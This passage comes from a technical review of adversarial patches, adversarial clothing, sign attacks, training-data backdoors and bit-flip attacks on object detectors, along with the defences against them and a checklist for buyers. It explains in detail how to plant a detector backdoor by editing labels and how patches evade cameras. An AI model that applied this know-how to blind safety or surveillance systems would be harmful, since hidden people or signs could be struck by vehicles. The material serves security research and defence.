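The team applied the patches digitally, without printing or photographing them, and had full knowledge of the target in each attack. The percentages are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a real camera.

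One of the picture collections offers some evidence about real cloth, because it shows people in printed shirts that earlier researchers designed to fool older detectors. When the team added no patch of its own, all eleven models found the person in at least 95% of those pictures, so a shirt that once worked can stop working when the camera gets a new model.

### The same patch at another threshold

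The figures above use a confidence threshold of 0.5 for the detectors with fixed classes and 0.3 for those that accept text. Liang and colleagues also tried others:

| Threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

| Threshold | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
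|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 18.2% | 63.6% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | 23.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% |

In two thirds of the pictures with the patch against YOLO11s, no well-placed "person" box scores even 0.1. The patches against Grounding DINO mostly push the scores just below the usual threshold, so lowering the threshold to 0.1 would undo nearly all the damage.

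These figures don't reflect false alarms, because the test counts a picture as a success for the detector if any of its "person" boxes fits, however many of the others are false.

### When a wrong box is worse than none

Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one. A misplaced box looks like any other detection, and the vision-language models don't output a score that might reveal the error.

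Suppose a person is 300 pixels tall in an image and wears a patch 50 pixels square on the chest. If the model draws its box around the patch instead of the whole person, software that estimates distance from the height of the box will place the person at six times the true distance. A robot or car that acts on that estimate may drive on. If the model had drawn no box at all, a second sensor or a recent track might have filled in for it.

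For a burglar alarm, by contrast, a missing box is probably worse than a misplaced one. A box drawn on the patch is still labeled "person" and may still trigger the alert, but without a box there is no alert. An empty list of detections looks the same whether the doorstep is empty or the patch has worked, although Liang and colleagues argue that the rest of the system can notice a missing box. A misplaced box does more harm mainly where the software needs the person's position, for example to decide whether someone has crossed a line.

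### Printed patterns in front of a camera

Several tests in 2026 did use printed patterns. Yan and colleagues had people wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square and photographed them 20 times at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to either side). The patch worked best straight on and at 1 to 1.5 metres. The paper treats 1.5 metres as long range, which may suit a door-entry camera but not one on a high wall. Its account of the printed test doesn't name the detector.

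*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which YOLOv5 gave a bottle a score above 0.90 when the patch was absent.

| Bottle | Distance | Angle | Top result with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 cm | 0° | "chair", 0.59 |
| Original | 50 cm | 10° | "TV monitor", 0.35 |
| Second | 54 cm | 0° | "bottle", 0.41, badly placed box |
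| Third | 54 cm | 0° | "bottle", 0.81, badly placed box |

The patch changed the label only on the bottle it was made for. Four results at about arm's length show that a printed patch can change a label, but not that it does so reliably.

Patterns that cover a whole outfit do better. Wang, Long and colleagues measured how often three designs hid their computer-generated person at different distances:

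| Clothing | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 1.4% | 13.9% | 28.1% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 93.0% | 60.8% |

The results in the first two rows improve with distance because the detector misses more small figures, whatever they are wearing. At 9 metres, random camouflage already hides the person about a third of the time, so the optimised pattern adds 29 percentage points rather than 61. The team also filmed people wearing the manufactured clothes indoors and outdoors. The optimised pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is the strongest recent result for clothing, but the team ran the detectors itself and did not test a commercial security camera.

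Movement makes it harder for a printed pattern to hide its wearer because cloth folds and stretches. *AdvSerial* (2026) compared printed designs on people in motion. When they wore no pattern, the detector found them every time.

| Design | Standing | Swinging arms | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture (2022) | 8% | 61% | 53% | 49% |
| AdvReal (2026) | 14% | 52% | 57% | 42% |
| AdvSerial (2026) | 9% | 29% | 36% | 16% |

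These are detection rates, so lower is better for the wearer. In a separate test at 3 metres, every design worked much better from some directions than from others.

Even when a pattern lowers the detection rate to 36%, a camera that tracks objects can still pick up the person using it. The tracker described earlier needs three detections in a row to start a track. If each frame has an independent 36% chance of detection, a ten-second walk at 30 frames a second contains about nine such runs, so the camera would almost certainly start a track. For someone who stands still for ten seconds, the chance is about one in six. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the pattern works best for someone standing still, which limits its use for getting past the camera.

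### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The best evidence on commercial products comes from cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) checked whether such results held across several cars.

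The researchers borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling US brands. On sunny afternoons, they drove the cars at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. The patterns came from three published hiding attacks, which the researchers had to rebuild because none of the code was public. They had no access to the cars' own software, so they optimised each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. Not every car reads both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They ran each one three times.

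The car read the sign correctly every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, the attack succeeded in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when their attacks were transferred to other models. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations.

Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. One used an attack that had transferred less than 20% of the time in its own paper. A low average success rate therefore doesn't mean that every product is safe, and owners have no easy way to tell whether theirs is.

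The team also found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one to three seconds, a car still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach. If there are ten moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign has to work only once, so with a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it succeeds in 65% of approaches.

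When the team applied this stricter measure to earlier attacks, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But memory can't explain which cars resisted the attacks on the road, because the one car without it resisted all six and the car that was fooled has it. The more likely explanation is that the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' detectors.

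Security cameras with tracking have a shorter memory of the same kind, and no published test of this size covers them.

### A wrapped Toyota

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read number plates and record passing vehicles, and many US police forces use them. On August 7, 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that designs patterns to defeat such systems. He and the YouTube channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026).

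The video of the test shows weaker results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped car was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera doesn't save a picture when its confidence is below 75%. With the whole body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows.

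That test had no control equivalent to the grey patch. Windows are a prominent feature of a car, so a plain wrap over the body and glass might have worked just as well. Carscoops doesn't report the number of passes, the distances or the speeds. The test shows that one camera missed one car under one set of conditions, but not that the pattern caused the miss or that other Flock cameras would also miss the car.

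Swearingen's larger claim rests on about 31 million digital tests, in which software generated a pattern, checked whether a detector still found the object, and tried again. He reports fooling all 11 open-source models he tested, some of which TechSpot links to products from Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. These results don't establish that the patterns can fool those products, because a company may train the same model design on its own pictures and add further checks. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) nevertheless concludes that they can.

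It is also unclear whether one pattern beat all 11. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem" and says he is still looking for a pattern that works on many at once. He keeps his strongest designs offline so that camera companies can't train on them, which also prevents independent testing.

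### A Hawaiian shirt

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert also had software try patterns against a detector to design Digital Camouflage, a brightly coloured shirt. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* reports that he tested it himself on an open-source YOLO model. The article doesn't give the model version, distance or success rate, and mentions no test on a deployed camera.

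Weckert says the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body, so the detector can't join its parts into one figure. The research on shape and texture gives little support to that explanation. His other suggestion, that saturated colours strongly activate the early layers, is more plausible, but the article reports no test of it.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater". In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he writes that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing. He also quotes a more sympathetic view, that the clothes can work as a visible protest even if they don't fool the cameras.

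### Privacy and safety

The case for these patterns is that people have no other way to refuse automated tracking in public. Swearingen describes his project as a way to "opt out of being tracked", and says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might follow the participants. Cameras would still record, but software could no longer search the footage as easily for everyone who walked or drove past.

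The record of plate readers partly supports this argument. Jalopnik reports that police officers have used them to stalk their wives, and that an audit in Los Angeles found that 32% of the cars Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false alarms. Roseville, California, reported that its cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. But hiding a few cars wouldn't correct those errors for anyone else, and a person could easily spot a wrapped car in the footage.

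One argument against using patterns to fool detectors is that people can't control which cameras the patterns affect. Cars also use object detectors to avoid people, and Yan and colleagues warn that a patch that hides someone from a security system could also hide them from a vehicle. An altered stop sign endangers people who never agreed to take part. Wrapping a car's windows blocks the driver's view whether or not the pattern works.

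There is only weak evidence that these patterns fool deployed products, which weakens both the privacy argument for wearing them and the safety argument against it. A shirt that fails on most commercial detectors gives its wearer little privacy but also puts them in little danger. However, the wearer can't tell which detectors it fools. It might have no effect on a street camera and still delay the braking of an approaching car. Being detected late by a car seems worse than being recorded by a camera, so the safety argument is stronger wherever there are moving vehicles. It is much weaker at a protest on a closed street, where the main risk is that people trust a pattern that doesn't work.

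## Defences against altered images and patterns

Patterns that hide objects from a detector work because ordinary training includes no images designed to fool it. The most direct defence is to add such images to the training data. Other defences limit how strongly the detector can react, change the detector from frame to frame, or cover the pattern before the image reaches the detector.

### Training on attacked pictures

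Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. In the notation of Lébé and colleagues, it solves

min over θ of the average of L(x + δ*, y)

where θ is the detector's weights, x a picture, y its correct boxes and labels, L the loss, and δ* the most damaging change within a size limit ε. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for δ*. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. If a dog picture has a loss of 0.2 and the inner step raises it to 3.0, the outer step works on the 3.0. In the next round, the attack has to beat the new weights.

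Training a detector this way makes it less accurate on unaltered pictures. When Lébé and colleagues did this with an SSD detector, its AP under a strong vanishing attack rose from 0.9% to 33.1%, but its AP on unaltered pictures fell from 78.7% to 64.1%. RobustDet, which uses different weights for unaltered and attacked pictures, does better on both, but *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a remaining gap of at least 20 points between the two.

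Those attacks change the whole picture faintly. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also trains detectors against printed patterns. It places a patch at random on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes affect the loss most. It then adds a faint change to the whole picture. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people, with each attack optimised against the defended detector.

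| Defence | No attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC (covers patches) | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| NAPGuard (covers patches) | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Training on faint changes | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The clothing columns use computer-generated people. The undefended detector found them with an AP of 86.4% when they wore normal clothes. PBCAT reduces accuracy only slightly here, but its benefit varies between detectors. Against AdvTexture, it reached an AP of 55.1% with FCOS but only 16.8% with a DETR-type model. The main tests did not include YOLO models. Training on patches alone did not help, as its AP of 35.4% against the 2019 patch was slightly below the undefended model's.

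### Limiting how far the output can move

A Lipschitz limit restricts a network's sensitivity through its design. A network g has the limit L if, for every picture x and change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares. With L = 1 and a change of size 2, a dog's logit of 2.2 cannot fall below 0.2, so its sigmoid score stays at 0.55 or higher. With L = 10, the logit could fall to −17.8, so the limit would give no useful protection. The layers' limits multiply, so ten layers with a limit of 2 each could enlarge a change by a factor of up to 1,024.

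LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, therefore holds almost every layer of an SSD detector to a limit of 1. The table shows AP on clean pictures and under a vanishing attack.

| Pictures | Attack size | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, clean | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (VOC) | 3 | 78.7% | 2.2% | 56.6% | 37.4% |
| Driving (KITTI) | 1 | 79.8% | 32.7% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
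| Runways (LARD) | 1 | 95.1% | 16.0% | 94.8% | 47.7% |

The driving test, where the result looks excellent, used a very faint attack. A change of size 1 spread evenly over a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels shifts each colour value by about 0.14 brightness levels, a tenth of the change in the VOC test. When the team raised the size to 3 in a different attack on the driving pictures, LipSSD kept an AP of 48.9%, compared with 7.0% for the ordinary SSD.

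LipSSD takes about twice as long to train but runs at normal speed. Adversarial training can strengthen it. A looser version of LipSSD combined with adversarial training scored 53.7% under a mislabelling attack, compared with 38.4% for adversarial training alone, but did slightly worse on the two attacks used in training.

LipSSD does not guarantee a whole detection, partly because it puts no limit on the layers that place the boxes. It is also a poor fit for printed patterns, which the team did not test. Changing all 7,500 numbers in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by half their range gives a change of size √7,500 × 0.5 ≈ 43. Even with L = 1, the inequality would allow a logit to move by up to about 43.

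### A detector that changes with every frame

A patch optimised on one set of weights often works less well on another. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the weights of a YOLO detector. A second network turns random numbers into small adjustments to those weights, producing ten variants of the detector for each frame. Each variant receives the image with its pixels shuffled within 4 by 4 blocks, in an order it has been trained to handle.

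A patch rarely hides an object from all ten variants. Where the variants disagree most about whether an object is present, the software keeps low-scoring boxes that it would otherwise discard. AdROD-I runs all the variants continuously, while AdROD-II starts them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | No defence | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
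|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on stop sign, team's own test | up to 100% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Printed patch on stop sign, outside test (high resolution) | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Printed patch on stop sign, outside test (low resolution) | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Rectangular patch on people, digital | 68.5% | 17.2% | – |
| Fixed patch on cars, digital | 91.3% | 24.7% | – |

The 100% figure applies only at 4 to 8 metres, while the AdROD figures in that row are averages over all distances. A third party recorded the pictures for the outside test with a wide-angle camera, which made the sign appear smaller. AdROD still helped, but attacks succeeded about six to twelve times as often as in the team's own test.

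AdROD-I lowers AP on normal pictures from 56.2% to 54.1%. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, it cuts speed from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. AdROD-II runs at almost full speed until an attack starts, then averages 13.9 frames a second. Someone who can repeatedly trigger the defence could therefore slow the camera, and capping the number of boxes would not prevent that.

Wu and colleagues also attacked AdROD-I with patches optimised on their own copies of its variants. The highest success rate on stop signs was 25.7%, up from 19.5% for a simple patch that ignored the defence. But when they optimised against ten variants at once, the rate fell to between 15.3% and 18.4%. Those patches fooled the undefended detector at most 33% of the time, compared with 73% for the simple patch. An attacker who knows about the defence can always reuse the simple patch, so the lower rates suggest that the optimisation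 worked badly and that a better one might beat 25.7%.

### Finding and covering the patch

Other defences find the suspicious area and smooth it or paint over it. LGS detects unusually sharp changes in brightness. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to recognise patches, and NutNet detects areas that don't resemble normal pictures.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such methods with 94 patches on 11 detectors. Without a defence, the average AP for people was 30.7%. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1%, NAPGuard to 75.9% and SAC to 60.9%. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video. It also tended to mistake people for patches in tests with printed patches.

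NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks, so accuracy in finding patches doesn't by itself show how well a defence protects people. Covering a patch also can't restore what the patch hides. At best, the result is the plain grey patch that Liang and colleagues used as a control, so the detection rate with a plain patch is roughly the highest this kind of defence can achieve.

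Patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, are harder to find. Zheng and colleagues say this is because they differ from the patches in the training data. Retraining on a wider collection raised AP by about 15 points on average. On an unfamiliar T-shirt pattern, SAC improved from 34% to 64%. Another method, Ad-YOLO, rose only from 18% to 22% on an unfamiliar cloak pattern.

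### Detections with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible pattern within stated limits. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it runs the detector twice, hiding first one side and then the other, which makes 120 masked pictures. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked pictures hides the patch completely. The software adds each box found in a masked picture to those from the full picture, unless a full-picture box already covers more than 60% of it.

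Suppose a patch covers the dog's head, to the left of x = 210. With the left side hidden, the detector finds the rest of the dog and draws a box from (210, 200) to (310, 400). That box covers 20,000 pixels, all inside the dog's true box of 40,000. The attacker may control the boxes from the full picture, but one of them can replace this box only by covering more than 12,000 of its pixels. So the final output must contain a "dog" box that covers more than 12,000 / 40,000 = 30% of the dog's true box. The test repeats this check for every allowed patch position and certifies the object only if every check passes.

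The published figures use a weaker standard than 30% overlap. An object is certified if at least one correctly labelled box is guaranteed to still overlap it, even slightly, when an attacker adds a single square patch covering 1% of the picture, whatever the patch's pattern and however much the attacker knows. The table shows the share of all labelled objects that are certified for a YOLO-type detector (YOLOR) and a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone (Swin).

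| Patch position | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| On it | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

Even without an attack, the detectors found only 80% of objects on VOC and 60% on COCO at the settings used. The bottom row matters most for patterned clothing, but 1% of a picture can be a large area. For the 4K camera in the earlier examples, it is a square 38 centimetres wide at 2.5 metres. At 10 metres, the square is 1.5 metres wide, enough to cover most of a person. A wearable patch would be much smaller at that distance, so the certified share might be higher.

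The guarantee does not cover false alarms or how well the box fits. It also assumes a single patch. In a test on 200 VOC pictures with two patches of half the size, the share of objects certified against patches placed on them fell to 5.1%. Certifying an object requires its true box and an unattacked picture, so nobody can check whether the guarantee covers a person in front of a live camera.

ObjectSeeker lowers AP by only about one point on normal pictures, but Wu and colleagues found that it took 97 times as long to run as the undefended detector. Xiang and colleagues ran it in 40 milliseconds per picture using eight graphics cards and other optimisations. It can also do worse than uncertified methods against a particular attack. In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, YOLOv3 scored 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. ObjectSeeker's advantage is that a new pattern cannot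 undo its guarantee for a certified object.

Recent progress in defending against patches has mostly been on classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved certified accuracy by up to 13.4 points over an earlier method, but it protects a classifier, which doesn't output boxes. Proofs against faint changes to the whole picture are even further from practical detectors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) requires software to prove that at least one box still reports the same object, but the detector it uses is an old YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone. The 2025 edition (*VNN-COMP 2025*) gives the input size as 52 by 52 pixels, less than 1% of the pixels in a 640-pixel frame.

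### Checks across frames, cameras and sensors

People usually leave a camera's view by crossing its edge, passing behind an object or shrinking into the distance, so AdROD-II treats a sudden disappearance as suspicious. Its tracker keeps predicting the missing object's position, and if the detector hasn't found the object again after three frames, AdROD-II runs the ten variants to search for it. To avoid this check, an attacker has to stay hidden from the moment they enter the view or vanish in a way that looks natural. Wu and colleagues suggest running the variants periodically to catch objects that the detector has never found.

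A second camera can force an attacker to fool two views, depending on how the system combines them. Suppose a pattern hides someone from each camera 60% of the time, independently. The system misses the person 36% of the time if either camera can raise the alarm, and 84% of the time if both must agree. The first rule suits a burglar alarm, though it could nearly double false alarms. It also makes a false detection easier to fabricate, because the attacker only has to fool one camera. If both cameras use the same detector, they may fail together, which would raise the first rule's miss rate from 36% towards 60%.

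Pairing an ordinary camera with a thermal one should make their failures less correlated, though there is little direct evidence of this for object detectors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a defence that uses visible and infrared images, but it was for classifiers.

### Why defences look better than they are

Many tests use patterns designed for the undefended detector, although a real attacker may know about the defence. With Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard reached an average AP of 85.8% in the standard tests by Zheng and colleagues, but only 47.0% when Li and colleagues optimised the 2019 patch against it. The two tests also used different patches and pictures, so the defence's weakness may not explain the whole gap. But in the tests by Li and colleagues, optimised clothing reduced AP to 6% or less for all ten defences that don't use adversarial training.

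A weak attack can also make a useless defence look effective. The detectors in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues scored 73.5% against one natural-looking patch, both with the SAC defence and with no defence. Reporting only the score with SAC would suggest that SAC works. Results are also hard to interpret without a plain patch to control for occlusion, as with the wrapped Toyota.

A defence that works for one kind of object may not work for another. Wu and colleagues cut one attack's success on stop signs from 72.8% to 19.0% by training a detector on attacked stop signs. On people wearing a rectangular patch, attacks still succeeded 67.6% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. A public tool, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), makes broader testing easier by running detectors on three sets of pictures with digital attacks and ordinary image faults.

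Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and changing light usually weaken an attack. This is a reasonable view of attacks, but real conditions can also weaken the defence, as PAD's mistakes with people show.

### What a buyer should ask to see

A buyer or auditor should ask for at least the following:

- **Normal performance.** Missed objects and false alarms with the defence on and off, using the exact model and confidence threshold on the camera and footage from a similar site.
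- **A full comparison.** Results with no patch, a plain patch and an adversarial patch of the same size, each with and without the defence.
- **An informed attack.** A pattern optimised with full knowledge of the defence, and proof that the attack works on the undefended model. If it does worse than a simple attack, the tester should try again.
- **Unfamiliar patterns.** Natural-looking patches and full outfits that the developer did not use in training, on every kind of object that matters to the buyer.
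- **Printed tests.** Video from the same camera at its working distances, by day and night, with results for complete walks past the camera as well as single frames.
- **The slowest case.** Time per frame on the camera's own chip while the defence is fully active.
- **The terms of any guarantee.** The size, number and position of patches it covers, what counts as a detection, and the share of objects that qualify.

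Test results apply only to the model tested, so the buyer also needs evidence that the camera protects its stored weights and accepts only signed updates.

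## Poisoned training data and altered weights

A detector that learned a backdoor from poisoned training data can still pass every ordinary accuracy test. Changing the weights of a finished model usually does cruder damage.

### Planting a trigger

Suppose the trigger is a small blue square. The attacker pastes it into some of the training pictures and edits the labels to suit the goal:

- For vanishing, the square goes on a dog and the attacker deletes the dog's box.
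- For a change of class, the box stays but its label becomes "cardboard box".
- For a false detection, the square goes on an empty step, with a "person" box around it.
- For delay, the attacker adds many small, overlapping false boxes near the trigger.

Training lowers the total loss over the clean and altered pictures. In the vanishing case, the model can do this by detecting ordinary dogs and ignoring any dog with a blue square. The developer's test pictures contain no blue squares, so the accuracy looks normal.

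### When poisoned data is not enough

Changing the data alone is less reliable than early work suggested. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues tested this approach on three detectors with COCO pictures in *BadDet+* (2026). When the altered labels gave marked objects a new class, the detectors reported that class for 99% of them, but still reported the true class for 45% to 76%. NMS compares only boxes of the same class, so both boxes survive in those cases, and a camera watching for people would still raise an alert.

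Hiding objects was harder. In the "data only" column, the attacker simply deleted the boxes of marked objects.

| Detector | Objects hidden, data only | Objects hidden, BadDet+ | Clean AP, no backdoor | Clean AP, BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35% | 97% | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40% | 98% | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| DINO (a descendant of DETR) | 97% | 98% | 50.4 | 44.4 |

Poisoning the training data alone hid nearly all objects from the DINO detector. It also cut the model's average precision (AP) on clean images to 38.0, a loss that a routine test would reveal.

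BadDet+ assumes that the attacker controls the training program as well as the data. This can happen when a developer outsources training or starts from someone else's weights. BadDet+ poisons 50% of the pictures. For each candidate box that closely overlaps a marked dog, the attacker adds a penalty to the loss. Apart from a fixed offset, the penalty is −ln(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid score for "dog". A score of 0.90 gives a penalty of 2.3 and a score of 0.10 gives 0.11, so training pushes the score down whenever the square is present.

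In photographs of real traffic signs with real blue squares on them, BadDet+ hid 60% to 85% of the signs, depending on the detector, compared with 93% to 98% when software added the squares. Poisoned data alone was generally weak, but it worked against YOLOv5. On digitally marked signs, it changed the label 97% of the time and left the true label in only 3% of cases, slightly better than BadDet+.

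Retraining on 50 or 100 clean pictures did not reliably remove the backdoor. In most cases, the vanishing attack still hid more than 40% of marked signs afterward.

### A mug as the trigger

A trigger in front of a real camera can appear anywhere, at any size and from any side. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained a DETR model with triggers of 10 to 40 pixels that always sat in the top left corner. When they then tried 144 positions across the picture, the attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average.

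DETOUR uses a mug as its trigger, pasting photographs of it from several angles into the training pictures at many sizes and positions. The paper reports 37% better attack effectiveness than earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy on images without the trigger. A guard would hardly notice someone carrying a mug. But a trigger that works from every angle is probably easier to set off by accident, and a detector that fails whenever a similar mug appears might reveal the backdoor.

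Detectors that take text descriptions can also contain backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), a trigger made the detector report a nonexistent object in the planned place in 94.4% of attempts on vehicle pictures. The attack meant to hide objects had a 100% success rate on one model. According to the paper, this figure can be misleading because, in many cases, the model may have stopped detecting that class even without the trigger.

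### A backdoor that causes delay

In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) poisoned 5% to 20% of a detector's training data with small false boxes. Their detector uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete frames. At the strongest setting, the trigger made the detector produce about 10,500 candidate boxes, and NMS took 39 times as long.

The whole system slowed by only 22%, to 49.5 milliseconds, because NMS had originally taken just 0.17 milliseconds. AP on clean images, at a pass mark of 0.5, also fell from 0.67 to 0.57. A milder setting lowered AP by only 0.02 but slowed the system by less than 10%. On a small Jetson computer, however, the attack raised the processor's minimum load from 53% to 75%, leaving less capacity for other tasks such as tracking.

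### Searching for a backdoor

One way to find a backdoor is to search for its trigger, a small pattern that makes objects vanish or change class. This requires assumptions about the trigger's size and shape, since the number of possible patterns is enormous. Another method checks for disagreement between the two stages of a detector like Faster R-CNN, so it doesn't work on single-stage detectors like YOLO. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that both approaches fail against backdoors that disrupt the whole scene at once.

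Their own method, DistScan, needs no trigger. It runs the detector on clean pictures, counts the classes among the candidates before NMS, and compares the shares with those in the training labels. Here is an invented example:

| Class | Share of training labels | Candidates, clean model | Candidates, suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 50% | 48% | 30% |
| Cardboard box | 30% | 31% | 25% |
| Face | 20% | 21% | 45% |

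The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are, and is 0 when they are identical. Calculated with natural logarithms, it is 0.0002 for the clean model and 0.038 for the suspect one. DistScan flags a model when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

Across 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, DistScan was right 97.0% of the time on average, 27 percentage points ahead of the best alternative. This accuracy is a best case because Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold on the same models used for the test. They also kept only strong backdoors, which cut AP from above 0.6 to below 0.05 when triggered. A backdoor that hides only people in one particular shirt would probably shift the class shares much less. DistScan also needs the class counts from the training data, which a camera buyer may find hard to get.

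### One wrong sign in a filter

A model stores each weight as a row of binary digits, often 32 of them, and one of these digits sets the sign. Flipping it turns 2 into −2. Take the Sobel filter from earlier, which gives 40 on an edge that is bright above and dark below, and 0 on a blank patch. If the upper 2 becomes −2, the top row is 1, −2, 1:

- On the edge, the top row gives 10 − 20 + 10 = 0 and the dark bottom row adds nothing. The total is 0, so the edge has disappeared.
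- On a blank patch of brightness 10, the top row gives 0 and the bottom row gives −10 − 20 − 10 = −40. The filter now responds strongly to nothing.

A backbone applies the same filter at every position, so one changed weight corrupts that filter's output across the whole picture. The bad values then pass to the layers that combine edges into curves and curves into dog heads. A changed weight in the last layer might affect only one class.

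In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) measured the effect on COCO by changing only the backbone.

| Model | Box AP before | After one flip | After two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8-seg | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The damage depends heavily on which weights are changed. In a test of 48 image classifiers, flipping the signs of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights did not consistently lower accuracy in many of the models. Flipping ten deliberately chosen signs cut accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48. An occasional random memory error is therefore unlikely to stop a camera from recognizing objects, but an attacker who can choose the weights can do so by changing only a few.

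### The dog and the bird

Galil and colleagues also show two models' results on one picture of a dog after a single flip. Mask R-CNN, with the ResNet-101 backbone, still outlined the dog accurately but gave it the wrong class. YOLOv8-seg no longer found the dog and reported a bird on its tail.

The Mask R-CNN result shows that location and class can fail separately, even though both depend on the same backbone. Separate layers in the head compute the class and the mask. In this picture, the damaged features were still good enough to outline the object but not to classify it. The team suggests that the model still located the object because the attack left the head untouched, but that can't be the whole explanation, since YOLOv8-seg's head was untouched too.

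The difference could come from the model's design, the particular weight that changed or the picture. One example isn't enough to tell which, and the AP figures don't help because they count a perfect box with the wrong class as a false alarm. Rescoring all the boxes without regard to class would show how often the location stays correct. A correct location makes little difference for a camera that alerts only on people, because a correctly outlined person labeled "bird" triggers no alert.

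### More boxes from a few flips

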